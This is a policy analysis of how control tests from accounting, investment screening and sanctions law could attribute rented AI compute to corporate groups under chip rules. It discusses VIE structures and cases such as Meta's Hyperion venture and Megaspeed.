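The accounting test can also clearly identify a primary beneficiary that doesn't control the company's servers, because the test is based on power over economic performance. Suppose a hospital chain and an AI developer set up a company together. The chain manages the company's clinics, which earn nearly all the revenue, and takes half of the profits. The developer decides which models to train on the company's servers. If the company were a VIE, the chain would probably be its primary beneficiary, since ASC 810 gives that role to whoever directs the activities that matter most economically. An attribution rule based on the accounts would then assign the compute used for the developer's training runs to the hospital chain.

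In a typical Chinese operating company, the same party holds both kinds of power, because one board approves the budget and the server contracts. The two are more often held by different parties in the vehicles that now finance data centers. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual design. A new entity acquires or builds the data center, with equity from several investors and debt from private lenders. The technology company typically takes a minority stake, commits to long leases and may guarantee part of the data center's value. Most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet.

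Meta's venture for a data-center campus in Louisiana, formed in October 2025, is a large example. Meta owns 20 percent, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the rest. Meta will lease all of the facilities once they are complete, according to Verdict's *Meta, Blue Owl Capital create JV for Hyperion data centre campus*. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta put its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, about 1.7 times the estimated development cost of $27 billion. That figure includes a guarantee of the property's value, capped at about $28 billion.

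Even so, Meta doesn't consolidate the venture. Following the ASC 810 test closely, Meta first considered the venture's purpose and design, and concluded that finding future tenants or buyers for the campus was the activity that most affected economic performance. The initial leases last only four years, with options to extend to 20, so the value of the buildings could depend heavily on what happens if Meta leaves. Meta concluded that it didn't have the power to direct the search for tenants or buyers, and was therefore not the primary beneficiary.

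That conclusion is debatable, because there is nothing to remarket as long as Meta renews its leases. IFR's *Hyperion irony* notes that the auditor treated the decision as a critical audit matter, which means that the question involved especially difficult judgment, not that the auditor disagreed. Under the 2003 version of the test, Meta would have had to calculate who absorbed most of the expected losses, and its guarantee might have been large enough to require consolidation.

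In July 2026, Meta announced a similar venture with the investment company BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta 2026). The venture has the same 80/20 split, and Meta will initially be the only occupant.

Neither the accounting treatment nor the share split determines who uses the computing power. In Louisiana, the $27 billion pays for buildings and for power, cooling and network infrastructure. If Meta buys the servers itself, a rule that counts chips by buyer will attribute them to Meta, whoever consolidates the vehicle or owns its shares. Attribution is harder when the vehicle also owns the chips. If an investment firm consolidated two such vehicles, and each leased 7 million TPP to a different AI developer, the firm's consolidated accounts would include both sets of chips. The firm would appear to have 14 million TPP, although it trained no models, and the two rival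 developers would appear to have none.

A regulator could avoid this by first attributing leased compute to the company that uses it, and then using consolidated accounts to find the rest of that company's group. In the example group, the users are the Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, and the Cayman parent's accounts link them. In Louisiana, the user is Meta, so it doesn't matter that Meta doesn't consolidate the venture. The rule would also have to refer to *consolidated* VIEs, because a company may mention many others in its annual report. Besides the Louisiana venture, Meta reports up to $5.79 billion of exposure to VIEs it doesn't consolidate, and a rule that counted every VIE in its filings would attribute their compute to Meta too.

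## Control tests in foreign-investment review and sanctions law

Accounting standards link a group to an operating company only if the group has both power over it and enough to gain or lose from it. Governments that screen foreign investors or freeze assets often require only power, and many of their definitions expressly mention contracts. Most of these definitions would count the example group as one customer. They differ in how many unrelated companies they would also link and in how much information someone needs to apply them.

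### The CFIUS definition

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its authority over a purchase often depends on whether a foreigner would gain control. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" to decide important matters affecting a company. The power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, proxy voting, a special share, contracts, an understanding to act in concert, or "other means".

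The regulation lists ten kinds of important matters, including mergers, the sale of principal assets, the choice of new business lines and the appointment of senior managers. Two of the ten bear directly on compute, one covering major expenditures and the operating budget and the other covering starting or ending significant contracts. The list isn't exhaustive, so a decision to rent a large cluster could qualify even if it fell under neither.

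The power of attorney is the one VIE contract that meets this definition by itself. It is a form of proxy voting that lets the WFOE choose the directors who approve the operating company's budget and server contracts. The WFOE has control even if it has let the founders run the company undisturbed for ten years. It would also have control if the founders kept all the profits, although it might then fail the economic half of the accounting test. The definition suits compute attribution because a company can direct servers without profiting from them.

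The other contracts add less to the case for control. The phrase "whether or not exercised" describes a power that someone already holds, whereas the WFOE's option is a right to acquire one. CFIUS has a separate rule for interests that convert into shares, which considers how soon the holder could convert and whether the holder alone decides. A secured loan doesn't normally give a foreign lender control either, unless the borrower has defaulted or is close to defaulting.

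The parties also can't avoid review by writing into their agreement that nobody gains control. The rule on covered transactions, *§ 800.301* (as copied by CustomsMobile), includes deals that could result in foreign control "irrespective of the actual arrangements for control" in their terms.

CFIUS can find control where the shareholding is small. The regulation gives these examples of a foreign investor in a US company:

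| Shares | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Limited minority protections and an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No |

The investor with 9 percent can block decisions but may have no power to order servers. Suppose an AI developer bought such a stake in a start-up, and each company rented 7 million TPP. Under the CFIUS definition, they would count as one customer with 14 million TPP, above the hypothetical 12 million threshold. Accountants would normally treat them as separate because the developer doesn't direct the start-up's main activities.

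A company can also have several controllers at once. In another CFIUS example, two limited partners own 49 percent of a fund each, but the general partner, who owns 2 percent, makes all the important decisions and is the only one in control. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. CFIUS only needs to know whether any of them is foreign. But if the three were rival AI developers and the fund rented 7 million TPP, a regulator using this test would add 7 million to each developer's total and count 21 million in all.

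### The outbound-investment rule

The United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has required Americans to report some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and has banned others. For AI companies, the rule depends partly on training compute. An investment may have to be reported if the company develops a model trained with more than 10^23 operations, and may be banned if the model is trained with more than 10^25.

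The rule restricts investment in a "covered foreign person", as defined in CustomsMobile's *§ 850.209*. The first half of the definition covers Chinese companies that do the restricted work themselves, and majority ownership can make a company Chinese for this purpose. The second half can cover a company anywhere, even in the United States, if it meets both of these conditions:

- It holds a board seat, shares or contractual power over the management of at least one Chinese company that does the restricted work.
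- More than 50 percent of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses comes from or runs through such companies.

In its draft, the Treasury had mentioned variable interest entities by name. It removed the words to make the text easier to read, but the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) confirms that contractual power "can be granted through variable interest entities". The Cayman parent in the example group therefore meets the first condition if its operating company trains a large enough model. Suppose the group's accounts for the year contain these figures, before the operating company pays its fee to the WFOE:

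| Measure | Whole group | Through the operating company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $400 million | $180 million | 45% |
| Net income | $80 million | $12 million | 15% |
| Capital expenditure | $50 million | $15 million | 30% |
| Operating expenses | $300 million | $165 million | 55% |

The parent is a covered foreign person because operating expenses are above 50 percent and one measure is enough. The Treasury included spending partly because young companies in capital-intensive fields may have little revenue or income. Spending is also the most relevant measure for compute, since rented servers are usually an operating expense and purchased ones are capital expenditure.

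The parent could escape the rule by moving $20 million of those operating expenses to its Singapore subsidiary. The operating company's share would fall to 145/300, or 48 percent, even though the contracts and the people in charge stayed the same. The Treasury preferred a financial threshold to a minimum shareholding partly because it considered the former harder to manipulate. That is plausible between unrelated companies, but a group can often choose which of its members pays a bill. The rule's ban on deliberate evasion might cover a transfer that had no other purpose.

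A Chinese company counts toward a measure only if it contributes at least $50,000. If a parent with $1 million of revenue got $40,000 from each of 20 Chinese companies, they would supply 80 percent of its revenue, but none of it would count. If it instead got $300,000 from each of two Chinese companies, the share that counts would be 60 percent. The US Treasury added this floor, which applies to each measure separately, to spare investors from investigating trivial relationships.

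A percentage threshold suits the rule's purpose, because an American who invests in a parent that mostly depends on a restricted Chinese business is in effect investing in that business. A percentage threshold suits compute attribution less well. If the rule measured compute instead of money, the operating company would account for 7 million of the example group's 14 million TPP. The group would still count as two customers, because the rule requires more than 50 percent and this is exactly 50. A group that rented 100 million TPP, including 20 million through its operating company, would fall further short, at 20 percent, even though the operating company alone exceeded the due-diligence threshold.

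Alibaba's major operating companies, with 12 percent of group revenue, would also fall far short of half on their own. The outbound rule could still cover the parent by adding the Chinese subsidiaries that the parent owns through shares, if they also do restricted work. A compute rule could borrow the phrase about contractual power without the percentages, because it must count the compute whatever its share of the group's business.

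The COINS Act, part of the annual defence legislation passed in December 2025, has since replaced the definition's financial test with one of 50 percent direct or indirect ownership, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Act also covers foreign companies "subject to the direction or control" of covered persons, which Covington (2025) ranks among the most meaningful practical changes.

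These two changes have opposite effects on VIE structures. The old financial test could cover a foreign parent that controlled a Chinese operating company, while the new wording covers a foreign company that a Chinese company directs. The new wording should therefore cover a Malaysian company that a Shenzhen group controls by contract, even if a Malaysian citizen owns all the shares. But the Cayman parent run from Singapore may no longer count, because it controls a Chinese company but isn't controlled by one.

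Skadden says it is unclear whether dropping the financial test will matter much in practice. An investment in the Cayman parent might still count as an indirect investment in the operating company, depending on how the Treasury writes the new rules. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* gives the deadline for those rules as about March 2027, and the existing rule applies until then.

### China's test of actual control

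Under the 2015 draft of China's Foreign Investment Law, written by the Ministry of Commerce, an investor controlled a company if it held at least half of the shares or votes, or if it held a smaller stake that let it choose half the board or strongly influence the company's decisions. An investor also had control if a contract, trust or other arrangement gave it decisive influence over the company's operations, finances, staff or technology.

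The example group's operating company would have counted as a foreign investment under this draft, because a Cayman company controls it by contract. That would normally have barred it from restricted sectors. But the draft let an offshore company with Chinese controllers apply to be treated as a Chinese investor. The group might have kept its licences if the two founders were Chinese citizens and held most of the parent's votes through special shares, but it would probably have lost them if a foreign investor controlled the parent.

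The ministry didn't settle how to treat existing VIE structures. Its notes on the draft offered three options: a group could declare that Chinese investors had actual control, ask the authorities to confirm this, or apply for permission to continue, which the authorities would decide on after considering who controlled the group.

The draft traced control to the people who control the highest company, whereas the US chip rules stop at the ultimate parent. The example group's Singapore subsidiary may escape the US headquarters test because its Cayman parent is run from Singapore. A test of actual controllers could still treat the subsidiary as Chinese, because the founders hold most of the votes and moving abroad doesn't change their citizenship. The test could also treat a company founded and run in California as Chinese if its founder is a Chinese citizen who still controls it, and it gives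 no clear answer for a listed group without a controlling shareholder.

The 2019 law left out both the definition and the procedure for Chinese-controlled groups. But "actual control" returned in the security review measures that China issued in December 2020. These require a foreign investor to report an investment before making it if the investment would give it actual control of a company in certain important fields, such as internet services or key technologies. An investor has actual control if it holds at least half of the shares, if it holds a smaller stake with significant influence over votes, or if any other circumstance gives it significant influence over business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

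Unlike the 2015 draft, the measures don't name contracts in that definition, though "any other circumstance" is broad enough to include them. The 2011 security review rules had expressly barred investors from using contractual control to avoid review. The office that handles these cases can therefore treat a set of contracts as control without needing a general law that does so for every company.

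China's competition regulator has been more direct in treating VIE contracts as control when it reviews mergers. China's merger law covers control acquired by contract, but for years companies with VIE structures rarely filed their deals, partly because approval might imply that the structure was lawful. In December 2020 the regulator fined Alibaba, the Tencent-backed publisher China Literature and the parcel-locker company Hive Box 500,000 yuan each for deals they hadn't reported. Guidelines two months later confirmed that a VIE structure doesn't exempt a merger from review. Deciding which companies have merged is similar to deciding which ones count as a single customer.

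### Influence over policy and control over output

Under British merger law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, even if it falls short of control. The CMA normally presumes such influence when a company holds more than 25 percent of the votes, since that is enough to block special resolutions. It may also look at stakes of 15 percent or more, and occasionally smaller ones, together with board seats, contracts and financial dependence.

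In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained outright control, so there was no new merger to investigate. It considered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power, which had recently decreased. A compute rule based on material influence would have combined the two companies' totals, though each trained its own models and they competed for customers. Such a rule would also link a cloud company to many of the developers that rely on its servers.

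Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 deals with this breadth by applying different tests to investors and ministers. Investors in sensitive sectors must notify the government when their stake passes 25, 50 or 75 percent, or when they gain enough votes to pass or block resolutions. Ministers can also call in a deal for review if it gives an investor material influence, but investors don't have to report a deal on that ground alone.

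More narrowly, the US tax law of July 2025 denies certain clean-energy tax credits to companies with close links to China and a few other countries. A company has such links if, for example, one foreign entity of a listed type owns at least 25 percent of it, several together own at least 40 percent, or such entities hold at least 15 percent of its debt. The right of such an entity to appoint a director or senior executive also counts. A company can also lose a credit if it makes payments under a contract that gives such an entity "effective control" over a power plant, storage facility or production line.

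Until the Treasury issues guidance on effective control, the law lists rights that amount to it. These include an unrestricted right to decide how much a facility produces and when, or who may buy or use its output. They also include the right to restrict access to the facility's important data and the exclusive right to operate or maintain essential equipment. Further provisions cover technology licences. The Treasury's interim guidance of February 2026, Notice 2026-15, focused on measuring how much equipment comes from prohibited suppliers and left effective control for later.

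These rights are easy to apply to a data center, where a regulator could look for whoever decides which computing jobs run, when they run and who gets the results. This would correct the accounting test's mistake in the example of the hospital chain and the AI developer, because the developer chooses which models to train on the servers. It would also avoid attributing a tenant's compute to a landlord or lender that had no say over the machines.

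But a test that only listed rights over output could miss a VIE structure. The WFOE's contracts may not mention servers, because the WFOE can choose directors who will rent them. In the tax law, the separate provision on appointing directors would probably cover that. The literal wording could also be too broad, because it could treat a supplier with the exclusive right to do ordinary maintenance on an AI cluster as the cluster's controller, even though the supplier doesn't choose any of the jobs it runs.

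### What happened when courts applied a broad test

UK sanctions law has the test with the most direct experience of private companies having to apply it. A British asset freeze covers companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) reproduces the two conditions from the rules on Russia, either of which is enough:

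1. The person holds more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, directly or indirectly, or has the right to appoint or remove most of the board.
2. It is reasonable to expect that the person could, "if P chose to", get the company's affairs run as they wish in most cases or in significant respects.

The UK and the US deliberately treat control differently in their sanctions rules. Under OFAC's *§ 546.412 Entities of which one or more blocked persons*, a sanctioned person's control of a company is not enough by itself to block the company's property, whereas British banks have to consider control for themselves.

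The second condition was at issue in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), in which two Russian banks were suing the businessman Boris Mints and others in London for about $850 million. Russia's central bank owned almost all of one of the banks. The defendants argued that the central bank's governor and President Putin, both under UK sanctions, controlled that bank, and they wanted the case put on hold. The Court of Appeal held that sanctions didn't prevent an English court from giving judgment for a sanctioned claimant, so the case could continue whoever controlled the bank.

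The judges discussed control anyway. They read the second condition broadly enough to cover anyone who "calls the shots", including through political office. Debevoise's *New Decision on UK Sanctions “Ownership and Control” Test* (2023) reports that they accepted that, on this reading, Putin might control every company in Russia. The appeal didn't depend on this point, so it didn't bind other judges, but a bank deciding whether to release a payment could hardly ignore it.

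A compute rule with the same wording could have an equally strange result in China. The government there has extensive legal and informal powers over companies, so a regulator might reasonably expect the government to be able to direct any of them. Twenty unrelated start-ups renting 1 million TPP each would then count as one customer with 20 million, and each would face due diligence because of the combined total.

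Within six weeks, the High Court took a narrower view of control in *Litasco v Der Mond*. A Swiss oil trader owned by Russia's Lukoil had sued for about €45 million under a rescheduled debt, and the defendants argued that paying would breach sanctions because Putin controlled the trader. Following *Mints*, the court noted that the regulations couldn't prevent a judgment. It also rejected the argument about control. The court was concerned with existing influence over the company's affairs, not control that Putin might establish if he decided to. EGA Legal's *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* summarises the outcome as a failure to prove that he had control in practice.

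Two days later, on 17 November 2023 according to Cleary Gottlieb, the government issued guidance on public officials. The guidance, as Comsure quotes it, denies that Putin controls all Russian entities "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency". Anyone alleging that he controls a private company needs evidence about that company.

A 2024 judgment, *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank*, then sorted control into four types. Comsure's *Decoding the UK's Sanction Ownership and Control Test* (2026) lists them, and most have a clear equivalent in a VIE structure:

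- An existing legal right to control a company, such as the WFOE's power to choose the directors.
- Control in practice without a legal right, such as a founder running two companies after their contracts have ended.
- Legal means of gaining control later, such as an option to buy the shares.
- Good reason to think that a person could exercise control if they wished, although there is no evidence that they do.

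The last type, which the British government calls "hypothetical control", is the hardest to apply. HM Treasury's worked example closely resembles a VIE structure. A sanctioned founder gives all of a company's shares to three associates and resigns as director. The associates run the company without consulting the founder, but an earlier deed still lets the founder nominate and remove most of the directors at any time.

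A right to appoint or remove most of the board satisfies the first condition, so nobody needs to predict what the founder might be able to do. The example group also meets this condition, provided the power of attorney lets the WFOE vote all the shares. The rules treat shares held by some nominees as belonging to the person whose instructions decide how the shares' rights are used. The standard VIE contracts therefore fall under the clearer part of the British test, while the argument over Putin was about the other part.

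In *EuroChem*, an English judge applying EU sanctions concluded that control of a company creates a presumption of control over all its assets, including those of its subsidiaries. The company can rebut the presumption by proving, for instance, that effective barriers keep the sanctioned person away from the money. Steinmetz (2026), in *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures*, thinks British courts may adopt the same presumption for UK sanctions but finds it hard to reconcile with their wording, under which ownership alone is enough.

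That approach would also suit a presumption that two companies linked by a full set of VIE contracts are one customer. The burden of proof would fall on the group, which has documents that a cloud provider couldn't get from public records.

### Officials reviewing deals and providers screening customers

When the US Treasury wrote the outbound-investment rule, a commenter suggested using CFIUS's concept of control. The Treasury refused because CFIUS determines control from the facts of each deal it reviews, while investors would have to apply the outbound rule themselves. Cloud providers would also have to apply a control test themselves.

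CFIUS gets a few hundred filings a year. The parties describe their deal and send the agreements, officials can demand more documents, and a full review and investigation can take 90 days or longer. Officials can approve a deal on conditions, so an uncertain finding of control doesn't have to end in a ban. The CMA took about 15 months to reach its conclusion on Microsoft and OpenAI. A provider that opens accounts every day couldn't work at either pace, and a group that has been checked can sign a new contract the next day.

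A provider can refuse to rent servers until a customer answers its questions, which gives the customer a strong reason to answer, but it has no power over people who aren't its customers. When the example group's Malaysian subsidiary applies for an account, the most revealing document is a power of attorney between two founders and a WFOE in China. The subsidiary may not have a copy, and the provider can't order anyone to produce one.

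Small error rates also matter more in screening. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 corporate customers, 20 of which belong to a larger customer's group without saying so. If its staff judge control correctly 90 percent of the time, they will find 18 of the 20 but wrongly link 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 links they report, or 16 percent, will be right. With a clearer test that wrongly linked 1 percent of the unrelated customers, about 18 of 28 would be right. CFIUS examines far fewer companies, most of which have come forward because a foreign investor is obtaining significant rights, so mistaken suspicions are less of a problem.

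Experience in Britain suggests that companies avoid customers when the control test is vague. Liability for breaching a financial sanction is strict there, as it would be under the suspended Affiliates Rule. HM Treasury suspects that strict liability has encouraged firms to turn away business when they can't tell who controls a customer. Steinmetz advises firms in doubt to hold the funds and record their reasons, partly because the law protects a firm from civil claims if it reasonably believed it was complying. A cloud provider in the same situation would probably suspend the account.

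Binns (2026), in *'Hypothetical Control' In UK Sanctions*, calls applying sanctions to "owned or controlled" companies one of the field's most difficult issues. The government asked for evidence on the test in February 2026 and received 42 responses. According to *Ownership and control*, a summary by OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces the sanctions, firms reported higher costs when they had to judge control from limited information. They paid for outside legal advice, ran extra checks or sent decisions to senior staff. The test remains unchanged for now.

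Those responses came from firms that would benefit from a simpler rule, so they may exaggerate the burden. The firms also said that hypothetical control arose most often with Russia, state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Their responses are much weaker evidence against a test based on a written right to appoint directors, which a customer can confirm or deny with one answer. The consequences of a mistake would also be milder in compute attribution than in sanctions. If a provider wrongly linked two customers under the hypothetical due-diligence tier, the customers would have to answer more questions, but nobody would freeze their assets.

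## Control that neither share registers nor filed contracts show

An ownership test misses VIE structures, which listed groups describe in their annual reports. It also misses at least four other relations, and companies publish much less about most of them. The table compares these other relations with a disclosed VIE structure.

| Relation | Who can direct the computing | Who benefits | Documents that would show it |
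|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed VIE structure | The group's managers | The listed parent's shareholders | Annual report, control contracts |
| Two companies with the same founder | The founder, if in charge of both | The founder and each company's other owners | Both share registers; loans and server agreements between the companies |
| State special-management share | The company's managers, subject to any state veto | Mostly the other owners | Articles of association, shareholder agreement |
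| Former subsidiary | The new owner, unless the seller kept some rights | The new owner, unless the seller still takes profits | Sale agreement, loans, supply contracts |
| Company that rents compute for someone else | The final user | The final user, while the renter earns a margin | Resale contract, payment records, access logs |

### Companies with the same founder

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company known for its low-cost AI models, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and used the fund's money to pay for DeepSeek's research. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip rated at 4,992 TPP, for a total of roughly 50 million TPP. Neither company is the other's parent, so a provider that traced DeepSeek's shares upward would reach Liang but not the fund.

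Share registers can still show the connection between DeepSeek and High-Flyer. In early 2025, Chinese corporate records showed that Liang Wenfeng held about 84 percent of DeepSeek, including indirect stakes. If he also held at least half of High-Flyer, a common-owner rule would link the two companies. A few large funding rounds could reduce his stake in DeepSeek to below half and end that link, even if he kept running both companies.

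It is less clear that DeepSeek and the fund should count as one customer. If DeepSeek trains a model on the fund's servers, that compute is DeepSeek's because DeepSeek uses it. If the fund uses the servers only to trade securities, adding them to DeepSeek's total would overstate what DeepSeek has. But a founder who runs both companies could reassign the servers at short notice.

Founders sometimes move chips between their companies. In June 2024, CNBC reported, citing internal NVIDIA emails, that Elon Musk had arranged for 12,000 H100s reserved for the carmaker Tesla to go first to the social media company X. Those chips total about 190 million TPP. Musk replied that Tesla had had nowhere to install them. He owned far less than half of Tesla, so even a common-owner rule set at 50 percent would have treated the two companies as unrelated.

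A regulator could link two companies with a common founder when there is evidence that compute, staff or money moves between them on the founder's instructions. The founder's name on both share registers would be a reason to ask for that evidence, but would be weak evidence by itself, since the founder may have left the management of one company to others.

### The state's 1 percent

Chinese state investors hold *special-management shares* in several internet companies. These are stakes of about 1 percent with rights that an ordinary shareholder of that size would not have, usually including a board seat. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing unit, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the unit needed the arrangement for its Chinese licences and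 that the arrangement does not affect business outside China.

Weibo, a social media company listed in New York, discloses in its annual reports that a state-linked investor with 1 percent of one of its operating companies can appoint one of three directors and veto certain content decisions and future financings. The other two directors can outvote the investor's appointee, so the seat alone doesn't let the state order servers or choose what runs on them. The vetoes could matter more, because the one over financing might stop the company from paying for a cluster, though it wouldn't let the investor use one.

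The CFIUS definition can treat a veto over important matters as control, and a compute rule with that definition might link every company in which the same state fund holds a share with such a veto. If ten competitors linked this way rented 5 million TPP each, the rule would count them as one customer with 50 million. English judges faced much the same difficulty when they considered whether President Putin controls every company in Russia.

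It makes more sense to keep attributing the compute to the company whose managers decide how to use it. The special share is still relevant to a security review, which might cover whether officials could obtain data or influence a model's outputs. If the articles of association let the state's director decide which computing jobs run, the attribution would change. The articles are worth requesting because the size of the stake is almost no guide to the rights attached to it.

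### Former subsidiaries and companies that rent for others

A group can also sell a subsidiary and keep doing business with it. In 2021, Huawei sold its x86 server business, now called xFusion, to a buyer backed by the Henan provincial government. After a sale like this, the seller's stake is zero, so an ownership test immediately treats the companies as separate. Former subsidiaries often keep buying from their old parents for years because their products and software were designed together. Treating them as separate is still usually correct, because a supply contract doesn't give either side the right to manage the other.

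The terms of the sale can suggest that the seller kept control. If the seller lent the buyer the purchase price, kept an option to buy the company back and took most of its profits as fees, it would still have much of what a WFOE has in a VIE structure. The US accounting test could then require the seller to keep consolidating the company. But a private seller may not publish the sale agreement or any accounts, and a share register records only that the shares changed hands.

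The other kind of company rents servers and resells access to them. Resale is an ordinary part of the cloud business, and the reseller may be independent of both the data center and the final user. Knowing who owns the reseller then does little to identify who uses the servers. If an unrelated reseller rented 7 million TPP and passed all of it to the example group's Singapore subsidiary, the group could use 21 million TPP. Even a perfect control test would count only 14 million, because the group doesn't control the reseller.

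### Megaspeed: the records, the investigators and the company

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is a former subsidiary of a Chinese group, and investigators in more than one country are still trying to find out where its chips went. Citing the Singapore company register, Liang (2026) reports in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* that Swiftdata owns all 10 million of Megaspeed's shares and that Tan Yong Pong is the sole director of both companies. At Swiftdata's registered address, the Straits Times reporter found an interior design business whose co-founder knew neither company.

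An ownership test would count Swiftdata, Megaspeed and any majority-owned subsidiaries as one customer. It is harder to establish who has directed that customer and whose computing it does.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Thairath Online reports that its parent, the Chinese gaming company 7Road Holdings, sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to Swiftdata, which Thairath Online describes as a shell owned by Tan Yong Pong. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that Huang had joined the board in March and left on 10 November, the day Tan became a director.

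Investigators give Huang a larger role than those dates suggest. Singapore police investigated Huang as "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs press release *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (12 November 2026). Huang was present when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, 19 months after leaving the board.

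The police closed their inquiry into Huang without charges in February 2026, having found insufficient evidence of any offence relating to possible inaccurate declarations by Megaspeed. However, they assessed that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down Huang's own role in the company. No court has tested that assessment. The police issued Huang a stern warning and barred Huang from returning to Singapore. By contrast, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA lawyer had told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as Huang made out.

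A cloud provider would have had trouble deciding which of these accounts to believe. Singapore requires companies to report who controls them to a government register, but the public can't search it, and its accuracy depends on what the companies report.

Claims about Chinese state involvement also vary in strength. *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, publicised an October 2025 letter that asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed and called 7Road a government-owned cloud company. Cheong more cautiously describes 7Road as a gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". Past state investment in a former parent is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish that the state has power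 over Megaspeed now.

The amount of hardware is unusually large for a company with so little public history. Thairath Online, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, reports imports of about 136,000 NVIDIA chips worth at least $4.6 billion up to November 2025. If each were only as powerful as an H100, they would total about 2.2 billion TPP, or roughly 180 times the hypothetical due-diligence threshold.

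Much less is known about the customers. Megaspeed's accounts hint that somebody else paid for its growth. AsiaOne reports that its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, while its cash flow statement showed only $844,555 going to investing activities. Its liabilities also rose to almost $3 billion, according to Liang. Suppliers might have given it credit, lenders might have paid suppliers directly, or customers might have paid in advance. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reports billion-dollar prepayments linked to AI computing rentals, which would fit the last explanation, but this is weak evidence for attributing chips to any named company.

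Megaspeed received unqualified audit opinions in those years, meaning its auditors were satisfied that the accounts presented the company's finances fairly. Such an opinion does not establish who used the servers.

Several inquiries remained open in late November 2026. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 9 November 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the department had stopped. A week later, the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement to correct what they considered inaccurate reporting, although Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that they didn't specify which reports they meant. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments promise to act on "any criminal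 conduct that may have occurred" but do not allege that any did.

BIS then added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List in a rule filed on 23 November, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" the diversion of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't say in the rule that a diversion occurred. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name each company it wanted to restrict, even those it could otherwise have reached through Swiftdata's shareholdings.

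One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Its presence in the same rule doesn't make it an affiliate of Megaspeed or prove that Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips.

Police in Singapore are investigating Megaspeed and six individuals over whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another destination, contrary to what companies had declared. The US and Singaporean inquiries were both continuing when Liang wrote *Megaspeed on US blacklist* on 24 November.

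Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations" (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). But on 13 November 2026 the Malaysian ministry said that its visits had been routine and had cleared neither Megaspeed nor its affiliate Speedmatrix, and that it was reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported chips (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). The day before, Megaspeed had announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips. That inventory could help to settle whether the chips are still where Megaspeed installed them, but a customer in China could have used a chip that never left Malaysia.

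### Chips rented from an unrelated company

Chinese developers have also used advanced chips that belong to foreign companies with no known ownership link to them. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers. If each chip had a B200's rating, together they would have about 83 million TPP.

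A larger case involves Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing data into AI data centers. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that most of its roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka were for Tencent, under a contract worth more than $1.2 billion with an intermediary. If each chip is rated as a B200, the whole site would have about 540 million TPP. At the time, US chip rules did not require a licence merely because a Chinese company rented computing abroad.

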